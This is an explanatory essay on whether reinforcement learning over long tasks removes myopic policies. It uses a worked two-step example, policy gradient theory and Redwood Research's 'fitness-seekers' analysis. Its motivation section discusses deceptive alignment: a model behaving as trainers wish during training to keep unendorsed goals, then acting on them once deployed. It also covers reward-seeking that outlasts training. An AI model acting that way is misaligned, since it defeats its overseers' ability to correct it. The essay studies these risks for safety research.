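# Does reinforcement learning over long tasks remove policies that care only about the present step?

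## Steps, returns and three ways of caring only about the present

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to train language models on long tasks, such as repairing a large piece of software or researching a question on the web. An early action in such a task may prove useful only dozens of actions later, so the algorithm has to pass credit for the eventual success back to the actions that made it possible. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether this training removes models that care only about the present, partly because a model can do so in more than one way.

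### Policies, steps and episodes

OpenAI's introductory course page *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. With a language model, the policy is the model itself. A step is one action by the policy, followed by a reward (the number that scores the action) or a response from the environment.

Whoever sets up the training decides how much fits into one step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training credits the actions of language models, describes two usual ways of dividing the work. When a model reasons through a mathematics problem on its own, each token (a word or a piece of one) counts as an action. When it uses tools or browses the web, everything it writes in one turn counts as a single action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, ends a step wherever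 the policy receives a reward or a response that it could take into account. By that definition, a thousand-word plan written in one go is one step, so a policy that cares only about the present step can still do a lot of thinking within it.

An episode is, loosely, one complete attempt at a task, but the dispute over how far ahead training makes a policy look requires a more precise definition. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the trainers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update to the model responded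 to anything after that. It may be much shorter. Calling each conversation an episode does not establish that training gives the model no incentive to influence the next one, and Carlsmith worries that readers will assume it does.

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), defines an episode as "a set of actions that share reward with the current action". An episode can be smaller than a transcript. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for checking it for mistakes, the checking is a separate episode. An episode can also span several transcripts if their outputs go into one shared score. Mallen's definition is easier to apply than Carlsmith's, because anyone who knows which actions each reward reinforces can identify the episodes from the training set-up, whereas Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is hard to measure.

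### Returns, and a task with two steps

The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor, γ:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ...

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number from 0 to 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. A late reward counts in full when γ is 1. When γ is 0, only the first reward counts, and Murphy calls the resulting agent "completely myopic".

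A small two-step task shows how γ affects which action is better. At the first step, the policy chooses between TAKE and PREPARE. TAKE gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 at the next step, while PREPARE gives 0 immediately and 3 at the next step. The policy makes no choice at the second step. The return is 1 for TAKE and 3γ for PREPARE, so the two are equal at γ = 1/3. PREPARE's return is 3 at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 0. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction will continue for another step. On that interpretation, PREPARE has the higher expected total reward whenever the second step has more than a one-in-three chance of happening.

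Most training algorithms compare an action's return with what the policy usually achieves, which requires two kinds of value. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking that action there. The action's advantage, Q − V, measures how much better it does than the policy's average. Suppose a policy currently picks TAKE and PREPARE equally often. At γ = 1, the starting state has a value of 2, the average of 1 and 3, so PREPARE has an advantage of +1 and TAKE an advantage of −1. At γ = 0, the starting state has a value of 0.5, so TAKE has an advantage of +0.5 and PREPARE an advantage of −0.5. Policy gradient algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, so the same experience makes PREPARE more likely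 at γ = 1 and TAKE more likely at γ = 0.

In a real task nobody knows the true values, so many systems learn to estimate them. The learned estimate is called the critic, and the policy whose actions it helps to score is called the actor. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a value turns a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. Much of the dispute comes from this conversion, because once the number attached to the present action sums up the future, a policy can maximize that number while ignoring the future.

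Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961. The usual solution for language models is crude. Zhang reports that the reward typically comes once, at the end, and that common methods then give every token the same advantage. In one set-up for software repair, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Under equal credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The TAKE and PREPARE task is easier because it gives some reward at the first step. Where all the reward comes at the end, every option before the last step has an immediate reward of zero, so a policy based only on immediate reward has no basis for choosing between them.

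### Three present-only policies and a contrast

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as selecting among computations inside a model according to the behaviour they cause. If reaching for nearby rubbish earns reward, training strengthens whatever circuit made the model reach for it. Selection pressure is this tendency to strengthen computations that produced well-rewarded behaviour and weaken the others.

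The same essay defines a "motivation" as a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. Saying that a policy "wants" reward in this sense is a short way of predicting its choices. It doesn't imply that the policy has feelings, or even that the network has an identifiable component that could be called a desire. This section distinguishes three policies that care only about the present.

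An immediate-reward policy chooses each action to maximize the reward on that step. In the two-step task, it compares 1 with 0 and chooses TAKE. It does so whatever discount factor is used in training, because the discount factor is part of the training algorithm, not the policy's objective.

A current-action policy cares only about the return that training credits to its present action. Mallen calls it a "return-on-the-action seeker". When training uses γ = 1, it credits 3 to PREPARE and 1 to TAKE, so the policy chooses PREPARE. When training uses γ = 0, the policy chooses TAKE. The policy values the 3 only because training will credit it to the present action, although choosing PREPARE may look patient from the outside.

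An approval-seeking policy tries to get a high score from an overseer for its present action. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, can include in the score a forecast of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues build such a score by adding the overseer's forecast to the immediate reward. Under their rule, TAKE scores 1 plus a forecast of 0, while PREPARE scores 0 plus its forecast, so the policy chooses PREPARE if that forecast is above 1. PREPARE actually brings a later reward of 3. The policy still chooses it if the overseer forecasts only 2, but chooses TAKE if the overseer cannot see the point of PREPARE and forecasts 0.5.

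Unlike all of these, the episode-reward policy pursues the total reward over the episode, so it chooses PREPARE because 3 is more than 1. Mallen's corresponding term is "reward-on-the-episode seeker".

| Policy | What it wants | Choice when training uses γ = 1 | Choice when training uses γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-reward | Reward on this step | TAKE | TAKE |
| Current-action | Return credited to this action | PREPARE | TAKE |
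| Approval-seeking | Overseer's score for this action | PREPARE if the forecast is above 1 | PREPARE if the forecast is above 1 |
| Episode-reward | Total reward of the episode | PREPARE | PREPARE |

At γ = 1 the current-action policy and the episode-reward policy act identically in this task, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them. Mallen makes the same observation about standard language-model training. With one reward at the end of the episode and no discounting, the return at every step equals the reward for the episode. In the two-step task, the two policies act differently for any γ below 1/3. At γ = 0.2, training credits PREPARE with only 0.6, so the current-action policy switches to TAKE while the episode-reward policy still chooses PREPARE.

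The current-action and approval-seeking policies also make the same choice when the overseer's score is the only thing training credits to an action, because seeking credit then means seeking approval. They choose differently when training credits actual outcomes and the overseer has misjudged those outcomes.

Forecasts also complicate the definition of an episode. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who, right after an action, predicts how many gold coins it will eventually bring and adjusts the model accordingly. If the predictions were perfect, the adjustments would be the same as if the supervisor had waited and counted the coins. Carlsmith still limits the incentivized episode to consequences that have actually happened and then influenced training, which excludes predicted ones. By that convention, training on forecasts has a short episode, however far ahead the supervisor predicts.

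### What training pays for and what the model pursues

The γ = 0 column covers only one-step training, in which each action is credited with its own score and not with later ones. Much of the literature calls this "myopic training". That term describes the algorithm, whereas "myopic cognition" describes a trained model whose goal does not extend past the present step. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021) stress this distinction in *Open Problems with Myopia*. They think one-step training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and they add that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

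The underlying reason is that a model trained with reward may end up pursuing something else that happened to earn it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The time horizon of a model's goal can differ from that of its reward in the same way. Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for the gold coins it gathers within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of gathering as many coins as possible over all time, which might score just as well in every ten-minute window.

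So training with a short horizon can, at least in principle, produce a far-sighted model. The current-action policy is the opposite case, since it cares about only a single action but does well under training with a long horizon. We therefore can't infer the horizon of a model's goals from the horizon of its training.

### Why the horizon of a model's goals matters

AI developers worry that a model might have goals they would not endorse and behave as its trainers wish so that training leaves those goals unchanged, then act on them once it is in use. Xu and Hubinger note that one can view this kind of deception as giving up reward now for reward later. They illustrate it with a button that gives a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. A model that doesn't press the button gives up present reward to avoid a larger loss later, and they would like models that reliably press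 it. A milder version of the problem appears in Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a proposal in which one model tries to shift another's estimate of the answer to a question. A persuading model that cares about later steps may reveal its information in tiny pieces to collect more reward over time, whereas one that cares only about the present step should reveal everything useful to its case at once.

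Indifference to later steps would weaken the motive for such behaviour, though Xu and Hubinger claim no more than that. In one variant of their example, the −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If it thinks the chance of being past step 1,000 is above 10%, its expected loss exceeds the +1, so it does not press the button even though it cares only about the present step. A model unsure whether it is still in training could be in a similar position.

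PREPARE has the same structure as refraining from the button. It gives up 1 now to get 3 later, and almost any long task worth giving to an AI system requires actions like it. An immediate-reward policy would therefore be of little use, though it would also lack the motive to deceive. Current-action and approval-seeking policies are of interest because they might choose PREPARE without caring about the later step. Whether it is reasonable to hope for this depends on which of these policies training over long tasks removes and which of them are really myopic.

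## The view that credit for later rewards removes policies that ignore the future

The immediate-reward policy is the easiest to rule out of the policies that care only about the present. It chooses TAKE, but PREPARE has the higher return, and training makes actions with higher returns more likely. If training continues for long enough on tasks where early work is rewarded later, it should increasingly favor a policy that considers the future over one that ignores it. In simple settings this argument amounts to a proof. How well it applies to real training depends on a few conditions, and on whether training by small adjustments can reach the better policy.

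### The policy gradient theorem

A policy gradient algorithm treats the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Let J(θ) be the expected return from the start of the task. The algorithm repeatedly changes θ a little in the direction in which J rises fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Computing this direction looks difficult. A change to the policy alters which actions it takes and also which situations it ends up in, and the second effect depends on an environment for which nobody has a formula. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient has a simple form all the same:

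∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

d(s) measures how often the policy reaches state s, with later visits given less weight by the discount factor. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in that state, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Q(s,a) is the total reward expected if the policy takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. Each action therefore contributes a parameter change that favours it in proportion to all the reward expected to follow it, and states that the policy visits often count for more.

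The formula has no term for how d(s) itself changes, which follows from expanding the gradient of a state's value. That value is the average of Q over the policy's actions, so its gradient has one part from changes in the action probabilities and another from changes in Q. Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and the parameters affect neither the reward for a given action nor the environment's response to it. The gradient of Q is therefore γ times the expected gradient of the next state's value, which splits into the same two parts. Repeating the split to the end of the episode leaves one term of the form ∇π × Q for every state the policy might reach, so the effect of a change in later behaviour enters the sum at the state where that behaviour happens.

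Q counts only the rewards that follow the action. Including earlier rewards would add noise but make no difference on average, because they are the same whichever action the policy now picks. Any number b that is the same for every action in a state contributes b × Σ_a ∇π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. The same cancellation lets an algorithm subtract V(s) from Q(s,a) and use the result, called the advantage. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into better strategies, points out that leaving out earlier rewards assumes later actions never cause them.

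### The two-step task with numbers

Language models choose among tokens with a function called softmax. Each option has a score, its logit z, and its probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all options. At the first step of the two-step task, the gradient on an action's logit equals the action's probability times its advantage.

Suppose the policy starts with a 10% chance of PREPARE and a 90% chance of TAKE. At γ = 1, its expected return is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The advantage is 3 − 1.2 = +1.8 for PREPARE and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for TAKE. The gradient is 0.1 × 1.8 = +0.18 on the PREPARE logit and −0.18 on the TAKE logit. With a step size of 1, one update raises the chance of PREPARE from 10% to 13.7%, and three more raise it to 54%.

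At γ = 0, the later reward of 3 drops out of the calculation. The expected return is 0.9, PREPARE has an advantage of −0.9, and the gradient on its logit is −0.09. One update lowers the chance of PREPARE to 8.5%, and further updates keep lowering it.

If p is the current probability of choosing PREPARE, the gradient on the logit for PREPARE is p(1 − p)(3γ − 1). Its sign depends only on γ, so training removes the immediate-reward policy when γ is above the break-even point of 1/3 and strengthens it when γ is below.

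These are averages over both actions, but the policy takes only one action in each attempt. A basic algorithm changes the logits in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, multiplied by the return. An attempt with PREPARE changes the PREPARE logit by 3 × 0.9 = +2.7, and an attempt with TAKE changes it by 1 × −0.1 = −0.1. Nine attempts in ten therefore make PREPARE less likely, even though it has the higher return. The average change is still 0.1 × 2.7 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.18, the same as the exact gradient. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes these updates in the wrong direction as noise that should eventually cancel out, although a long task has far more noise to cancel.

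### Training with a critic

Many algorithms reduce the noise by learning a value estimate, and Sutton and colleagues thought this essential for learning quickly. In one-step actor-critic training, the critic's estimate stands in for every reward after the first. After each action the algorithm computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the state in which the policy acted, and s′ is the state that followed. A positive δ means the outcome was better than the critic estimated, so the algorithm makes the action more likely. It also uses δ to correct the critic.

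Suppose that γ = 1 and that the critic is untrained, with V = 0 everywhere. TAKE produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, while PREPARE produces an error of 0. For a policy with a 10% chance of PREPARE, the average push on the PREPARE logit is −0.09, the same as with γ = 0. Although γ = 1 gives later rewards full weight, the actor at first moves towards TAKE, as it would in one-step training.

This changes as the critic learns. Each time the policy chooses PREPARE, the next step gives a reward of 3, and the critic raises v, its estimate for the state that PREPARE leads to. The average push on the PREPARE logit is 0.09 × (v − 1). The estimate for the starting state cancels because it is the same for both actions. The push becomes positive once v passes 1 and reaches the correct +0.18 when v is 3. If each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the actual reward, v passes 1 on the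 fourth visit. With PREPARE chosen about once in ten attempts, the actor moves in the wrong direction for roughly the first forty attempts, and somewhat longer in practice because PREPARE becomes rarer in the meantime. An actor that learns much faster than its critic could almost stop choosing PREPARE before the critic learns its value.

So the actor's update covers only one step, and any foresight the system has is in the critic. When rewards are delayed longer, information about them has to travel back through the critic's estimates. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that disputes that trained agents must end up pursuing reward, describes how this works in value iteration, a related method. A large reward in a distant state first raises the value of the states next to it, then the value of their neighbours, until it "ripples back" to states far away.

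The critic also has to distinguish between states that lead to different later rewards. If it gave the same estimate v to the state after TAKE and the state after PREPARE, the errors would be 1 + v and v (before subtracting the starting state's estimate), so TAKE's error would be larger whatever the value of v. Sutton and colleagues found that using an approximate critic's estimates in place of the true Q leaves the gradient exact if the critic has finished learning and its form matches the policy's. John Tsitsiklis suggested that only critics that are linear in certain features may satisfy the matching condition, so the result offers little assurance about the large neural networks used in practice.

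### Why a short-sighted policy should not be a resting point

The gradient gives the direction of a single update. The policy improvement theorem, a result from dynamic programming, supports the stronger claim that an ideal learning process cannot stop at a policy that gives up later reward.

Take a policy π and an alternative π′. Suppose that in every state, following π′ for one action and then returning to π does at least as well as following π throughout:

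Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s) for every state s

Then, from every state, always following π′ is at least as good as following π, and it is strictly better from any state where the inequality is strict. This is because, by assumption, replacing only π's first action with the one π′ would take does not lower the return. The same replacement is harmless at the next state, and so on until every action comes from π′.

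A policy that always chooses TAKE has a value of 1 at the starting state when γ = 1. Choosing PREPARE there has a value of 3, so the theorem guarantees that switching improves the policy. A method called policy iteration computes the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats. In a task with finitely many states and actions, it must end at an optimal policy, because each round strictly improves the policy until no improvement is possible, and the number of policies is finite. It can therefore end at an immediate-reward policy only if no far-sighted policy would earn a higher return.

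This argument applies to real training only if three conditions hold. First, the training tasks must include delayed consequences large enough to change which action is best. If PREPARE brought only 0.5 at the second step, TAKE would be the better choice at every discount factor, and training would not select against a policy that ignores the future. Long tasks for language models probably meet this condition easily. Their reward usually comes only at the end, so a policy that seeks only immediate reward should lose to almost any policy that does useful work before then.

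The policy must also try the better action now and then. The factor p(1 − p) in the gradient becomes very small when PREPARE is rare. At γ = 1, the gradient is 0.18 when PREPARE has a 10% chance, about 0.02 at 1%, and two millionths at one in a million. A policy that never tries PREPARE gets no update towards it. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses drug addiction to argue that learning does not always lead to the pursuit of reward. Someone who never takes a drug has no experience of its reward for their learning algorithm to learn from, so the algorithm does not force them to become an addict.

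Finally, the credit window must cover the delay. If the trainers ended the episode after the first step and gave the following state no value, PREPARE would earn 0, just as it does at γ = 0. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a model rewarded for ten minutes of gathering gold coins, which could "ignore post-ten-minute consequences without gradient descent pushing it to stop". Carlsmith also mentions the "slack" in training, which may let a goal survive even if it earns somewhat less reward than the best alternative. We should therefore expect training to act reliably against short-sightedness only where short-sightedness noticeably reduces reward.

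### Whether small steps can reach the far-sighted policy

Policy iteration can switch to a completely different action in every state at once, whereas gradient descent makes small changes to the policy it already has. The convergence result of Sutton and colleagues guarantees only a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves. The immediate-reward policy may be locally optimal, in which case training might never replace it.

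In some tasks, a policy that ignores the future can survive training even though the training objective includes later rewards. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a chain of states in which the agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. Each period at the left end costs 1, each period in between costs 2, and the right end is free. Over a long enough horizon, the best policy goes right all the way. A policy that always goes left stays at the left end and pays 1 each period. If it went right once, it would pay 2 in the next state and then come straight back. This detour raises the total cost, so the gradient doesn't favor going right. The policy also gets no updates about how to act further along the chain, because it never gets there. Always going left is therefore a local optimum.

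The difficulty is that Q measures an action's value with the rest of the policy held fixed. This can be shown in the two-step task by adding a choice after PREPARE between USE, which earns the 3, and WASTE, which earns nothing. Suppose the policy starts with a 10% chance of PREPARE and a 10% chance of USE. PREPARE is then worth only 0.3 under the current policy, less than the 1 from TAKE. At γ = 1 the gradient on the PREPARE logit is −0.063, so training makes PREPARE less likely. The gradient on the USE logit is +0.027, because the policy occasionally reaches that choice and USE earns more than WASTE. With exact gradients and small steps, the chance of PREPARE falls to about 2.5% before the chance of USE reaches one in three. After that, PREPARE is worth more than TAKE, and training makes PREPARE more likely.

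The recovery depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If USE starts at 1% instead of 10%, the chance of PREPARE falls below one in a hundred trillion before it starts to rise. The policy still ends up choosing PREPARE in theory, but in any real training run it would never try PREPARE again.

Bhandari and Russo also give the best reply to the objection. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, a policy gradient objective has no bad stopping points if it meets three requirements. The starting states must cover the important parts of the task. The set of available policies must be "closed under policy improvement", meaning that the improved version of any policy in the set is also in it. The problem of choosing the best single action must have no bad stopping points of its own. Tasks with finitely many states and actions satisfy the last two requirements if the policy can choose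 its action probabilities freely in every state.

Starting states make a large difference in the task with USE and WASTE. If some episodes began just after PREPARE, the policy would learn to choose USE no matter how rarely it chose PREPARE. Once it had learned to choose USE, PREPARE would be worth nearly 3 and the gradient would favour it. In the chain, if some episodes began near the right end, the policy would likewise learn to go right from those states, and the benefit would then spread to states further left.

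Bhandari and Russo give an example that violates the closure requirement. Their task has two states, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right carries none, and moving either way carries a penalty of 2. When γ is above 1/2, the best policy is to always choose right. But they restrict the policy to a single probability of choosing right, the same in both states. If that probability starts low, raising it slightly means that the agent sometimes incurs a penalty of 2 by moving right and then usually another 2 by moving back. Gradient descent therefore lowers the probability to zero, even though the restricted set includes the best policy. The natural improvement would be to choose right when on the right and keep choosing left when on the left, but a policy with one shared probability cannot do that. Gradient descent does not get stuck this way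 if the policy can treat the two states differently, provided that some episodes start on the right.

Other work extends the reply to softmax policies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent converges to the best policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state in training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves, under a similar assumption, that the shortfall from the best policy after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

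Even when training is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, it can take extremely long. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks in which training needs at least as many updates as the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. This happens even with exact gradients, a reasonable starting policy and good coverage of the starting states. The guarantee can also fail when actions share parameters, as they do in any neural network. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with a single decision and no delayed reward. From certain starting parameters, the probability of the best action never exceeds about 5% of the probability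 of one particular worse action, however long training continues.

These results show that credit for later rewards does not always produce a far-sighted policy. But if the policy sometimes takes the preparatory action and follows through on it often enough, the gradient favours preparation from the first update or, with a critic, once the critic has learned the value of preparing. A language model that has already learned from human text how to plan and carry out work will often meet these conditions, so training it on long tasks is unlikely to result in an immediate-reward policy. Such a policy is more likely to survive where success requires several unfamiliar actions in a row.

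### Behaviour and motive

The policy gradient theorem involves only behaviour: which states the policy reaches, how likely it is to take each action, and what return follows. If two policies choose every action with the same probability in every training situation, they have the same expected return, even if their goals differ. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect training to remove behaviour that gives up a larger later reward, but it doesn't establish the motive of a policy that avoids such behaviour.

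Training does not remove a policy that maximizes only immediate reward if its choices happen to be the best ones over the whole episode. If the trainers gave the reward of 3 for PREPARE immediately, such a policy would choose PREPARE, and training at γ = 1 would reinforce that choice. The current-action and episode-reward policies both choose PREPARE at γ = 1 without that change, so training that removes TAKE does not, on these grounds, favour one over the other.

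## The view that a policy can care only about its current action and still be selected

At γ = 1, the current-action policy chooses PREPARE only because training credits PREPARE with more reward than TAKE. In a January 2026 essay on "fitness-seekers" for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argued that training on long tasks could plausibly produce such a policy. Mallen also thinks it might be safer than one that pursues reward over the whole episode, and just as useful.

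### Wanting the number that training reinforces

Policy gradient training reinforces an action in proportion to its return, so a policy that wants only a high return on its present action wants exactly what gets it reinforced. Mallen calls policies "fitness-seekers" if they aim at being selected, or at something that closely causes selection. Their one simple goal applies in every task, and they don't need to treat reward as a means to a more distant end.

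Mallen argues that return "screens off" selection from reward, a phrase from the study of cause and effect. An action leads to rewards, the rewards add up to a return, and the return determines how training changes the policy. Once we know the return, knowing the separate rewards adds no information about that change. For example, PREPARE earns 0 and then 3. At γ = 1, training reinforces it as much as an action that earns 3 and then 0. At a lower γ, PREPARE earns the same rewards but has a smaller return, so training reinforces it correspondingly less. A month earlier, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* had treated reward itself as what determines selection, on the simplifying assumption that training reinforces actions in proportion to the reward for the episode.

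Mallen describes the difference between the two policies in terms of an action's "terminal allies", the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing it does. An action is allied with every action that shares its reward under an episode-reward policy, but only with itself under a current-action policy, which Mallen calls "perfectly selfish". Treating each action as a small agent is shorthand. The same network produces all the actions, but under a current-action policy it pursues the return on step 5 at step 5 and the return on step 6 at step 6, so at step 5 it has no standing reason to make things go well for step 6.

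### Why choosing the larger number is enough

A policy that cares only about its current action can still do as well as any other on a long task. This follows from a result about optimal values, which rests on a principle that Richard Bellman stated in 1954. The principle is that, whatever the first decision was, an optimal policy's remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that decision led to. *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) quotes it in full.

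Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible, and let V*(s) be the largest of these numbers in state s. If the action earns r and leads to state s′, then

Q*(s,a) = r + γV*(s′)

Where chance affects the outcome, the right-hand side is an average. Now take a "greedy" policy, which looks at the Q* values in its current state and picks the action with the largest. The action it picks has a Q* equal to V*(s), so V*(s) = r + γV*(s′). In the next state it does the same, so V*(s′) = r′ + γV*(s″). Substituting each equation into the one before it, up to the end of the episode, gives

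V*(s) = r + γr′ + γ²r″ + ...

The left-hand side is the best return any policy could collect, and the right-hand side is the return the greedy policy collects, so no policy beats the greedy one.

In the two-step task at γ = 1, the greedy policy chooses PREPARE because its Q-value is 3, compared with 1 for TAKE. The Q-values already account for the second step, so a policy supplied with them doesn't have to value that step, or even represent that there is one.

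In the version of the task where PREPARE is followed by a choice between USE and WASTE, a current-action policy at the second step chooses USE, which is worth 3, over WASTE, which is worth 0. At the first step, it chooses PREPARE because it can rely on choosing USE later. Together, these choices make the best plan. But while the policy still rarely chooses USE, PREPARE is worth less than TAKE, and a current-action policy that forecast this correctly would choose TAKE. Greedy choices are optimal when they are based on the optimal values, but a policy in the middle of training has only the values that follow from its current behaviour. A current-action policy therefore needs good forecasts of its own later behaviour, although it does not care about that behaviour for its own sake.

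### When the two policies make the same choices

The current-action and episode-reward policies always agree when an episode has a single reward at the end and no discounting. Mallen concludes that the two would be equally fit if all of training looked like this. Any selection between them would then depend on something other than the credit that training assigns.

Mallen goes on to say that return "does not in general equal reward-on-the-episode", and that this can select for the current-action policy. The two numbers certainly differ, but that alone doesn't make the policies choose differently. With ordinary discounting, the return from the first step splits into a part before step t and a part from step t onwards:

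G_0 = (r_0 + γr_1 + ... + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1}) + γ^t G_t

By the time the policy acts at step t, it can no longer change the rewards in the bracket. The factor γ^t shrinks the value of every remaining option in the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged. At γ = 0.9 and t = 2, for example, it multiplies them all by 0.81. Whatever maximizes G_t therefore also maximizes G_0, so both objectives favor the same actions from step t onwards. Mallen accepts in a footnote that, under exponential discounting, the policy at each step would willingly hand control to the policy at the next.

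The agreement depends on exponential discounting. Suppose instead that a reward one step away counted for 1/2 of its value and a reward two steps away for 1/3. At step 1 the policy can take 3 immediately or wait and receive 5 at step 2. From step 0, taking is worth 3/2 = 1.5 and waiting is worth 5/3 = 1.67, so waiting is better. At step 1, taking is worth 3 and waiting is worth only 2.5, so taking is better. At each step, the policy would try to restrict its choices at the next. Standard training does not weight rewards this way.

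A current-action policy can also differ from a policy that maximizes the undiscounted total, as it does in the two-step task when γ is below 1/3. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a similar case in which an agent can have a reward of 1 immediately or 2 two steps later. At γ = 1/2 the later reward counts as only 0.5, and training converges on taking the 1, which gives the lowest total. But this choice results from discounting, which applies at every step. A policy that added up the episode's rewards with the same discount would make the same choice, so the example doesn't show a conflict between what is best for one action and what is best for another.

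The argument from G_0 and G_t assumes that a policy can choose freely in every state, but a network with limited capacity shares parameters across states and may be unable to do so. When γ is small, as Thomas and colleagues point out, doing well in the first state can then conflict with doing well in later ones. The exact gradient of the return from the start resolves such conflicts in favour of early steps, because it multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, an action at step 50 would get about half a percent of the weight of one at the start. Practical algorithms usually drop this factor because learning goes badly with it. They reinforce each action according to the return from that step onward, which is closer to the objective of a policy that cares only about its current action. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight well-known algorithms, including PPO, which is widely used on language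 models. All the implementations left the factor out, and only one of the eight papers acknowledged the omission.

Nota and Thomas proved that for any γ below 1 the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their proof, an agent must make the right choice twice in a row to earn a reward of 1. Let x be the probability of the right choice at the first step and y the probability at the second. Leaving aside how fast each probability responds to its parameter, the usual update pushes x up in proportion to γy and y up in proportion to x, whereas the true gradient would have the γ in both places. No single objective has slopes that match the usual update. Both pushes are still upwards, so training favours the right choice at both steps.

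In another of their examples, the two steps do push the policy in opposite directions. Here γ is 0, and one parameter sets the probability of choosing A over B in every state. At the first step, A earns 2 more than B. At the second, A earns 4 less immediately but leads to a much larger reward afterwards. Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B earns −99. Because the second step pushes towards B twice as strongly as the first pushes towards A, training converges on always choosing B, which gives the lowest total reward and the lowest reward at the first step. With the factor γ^t included, only the first step would have counted, and training would have converged on A.

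A policy able to treat the two states differently would choose A and then B, with no trade-off between them. Large networks can usually distinguish the situations they are in, and at γ = 1 the usual update is the true gradient, so this kind of conflict is probably minor in language model training. Mallen's general statement is therefore too broad, since several rewards and a discount factor don't by themselves make actions selfish towards one another.

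### Giving up one point so that the next action gains five

The two policies do behave differently when each action has its own score and training doesn't credit earlier actions with that score. For example, a coding agent might receive a shared reward of 10 at the end of an attempt, plus a separate approval score from an overseer for each turn. In the current turn, the agent can write notes that will make the next turn easier. The notes clutter its answer, so the overseer deducts 1 point, but the next turn then goes much better and scores 5 points higher.

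| Choice | Shared final reward | Approval for this action | Approval for next action | Credit to this action | Total for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the notes | 10 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Write the notes | 10 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The current-action policy skips the notes because 14 is more than 13. The episode-reward policy writes them because 20 is more than 16. (Mallen reserves "reward-on-the-episode" for cases with a single reward. A policy that wanted only the shared 10 would be indifferent here.)

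Training favors the current-action policy. If p is the probability of writing the notes, the gradient on that option's logit is p(1 − p) × (13 − 14), which is negative. One update with a step size of 1 lowers p from 50% to 38%. Whenever such an opportunity came up, training would therefore make an episode-reward policy's choice less likely and reinforce the choice a current-action policy would already be making. How much this matters depends on how often these opportunities arise and how large they are.

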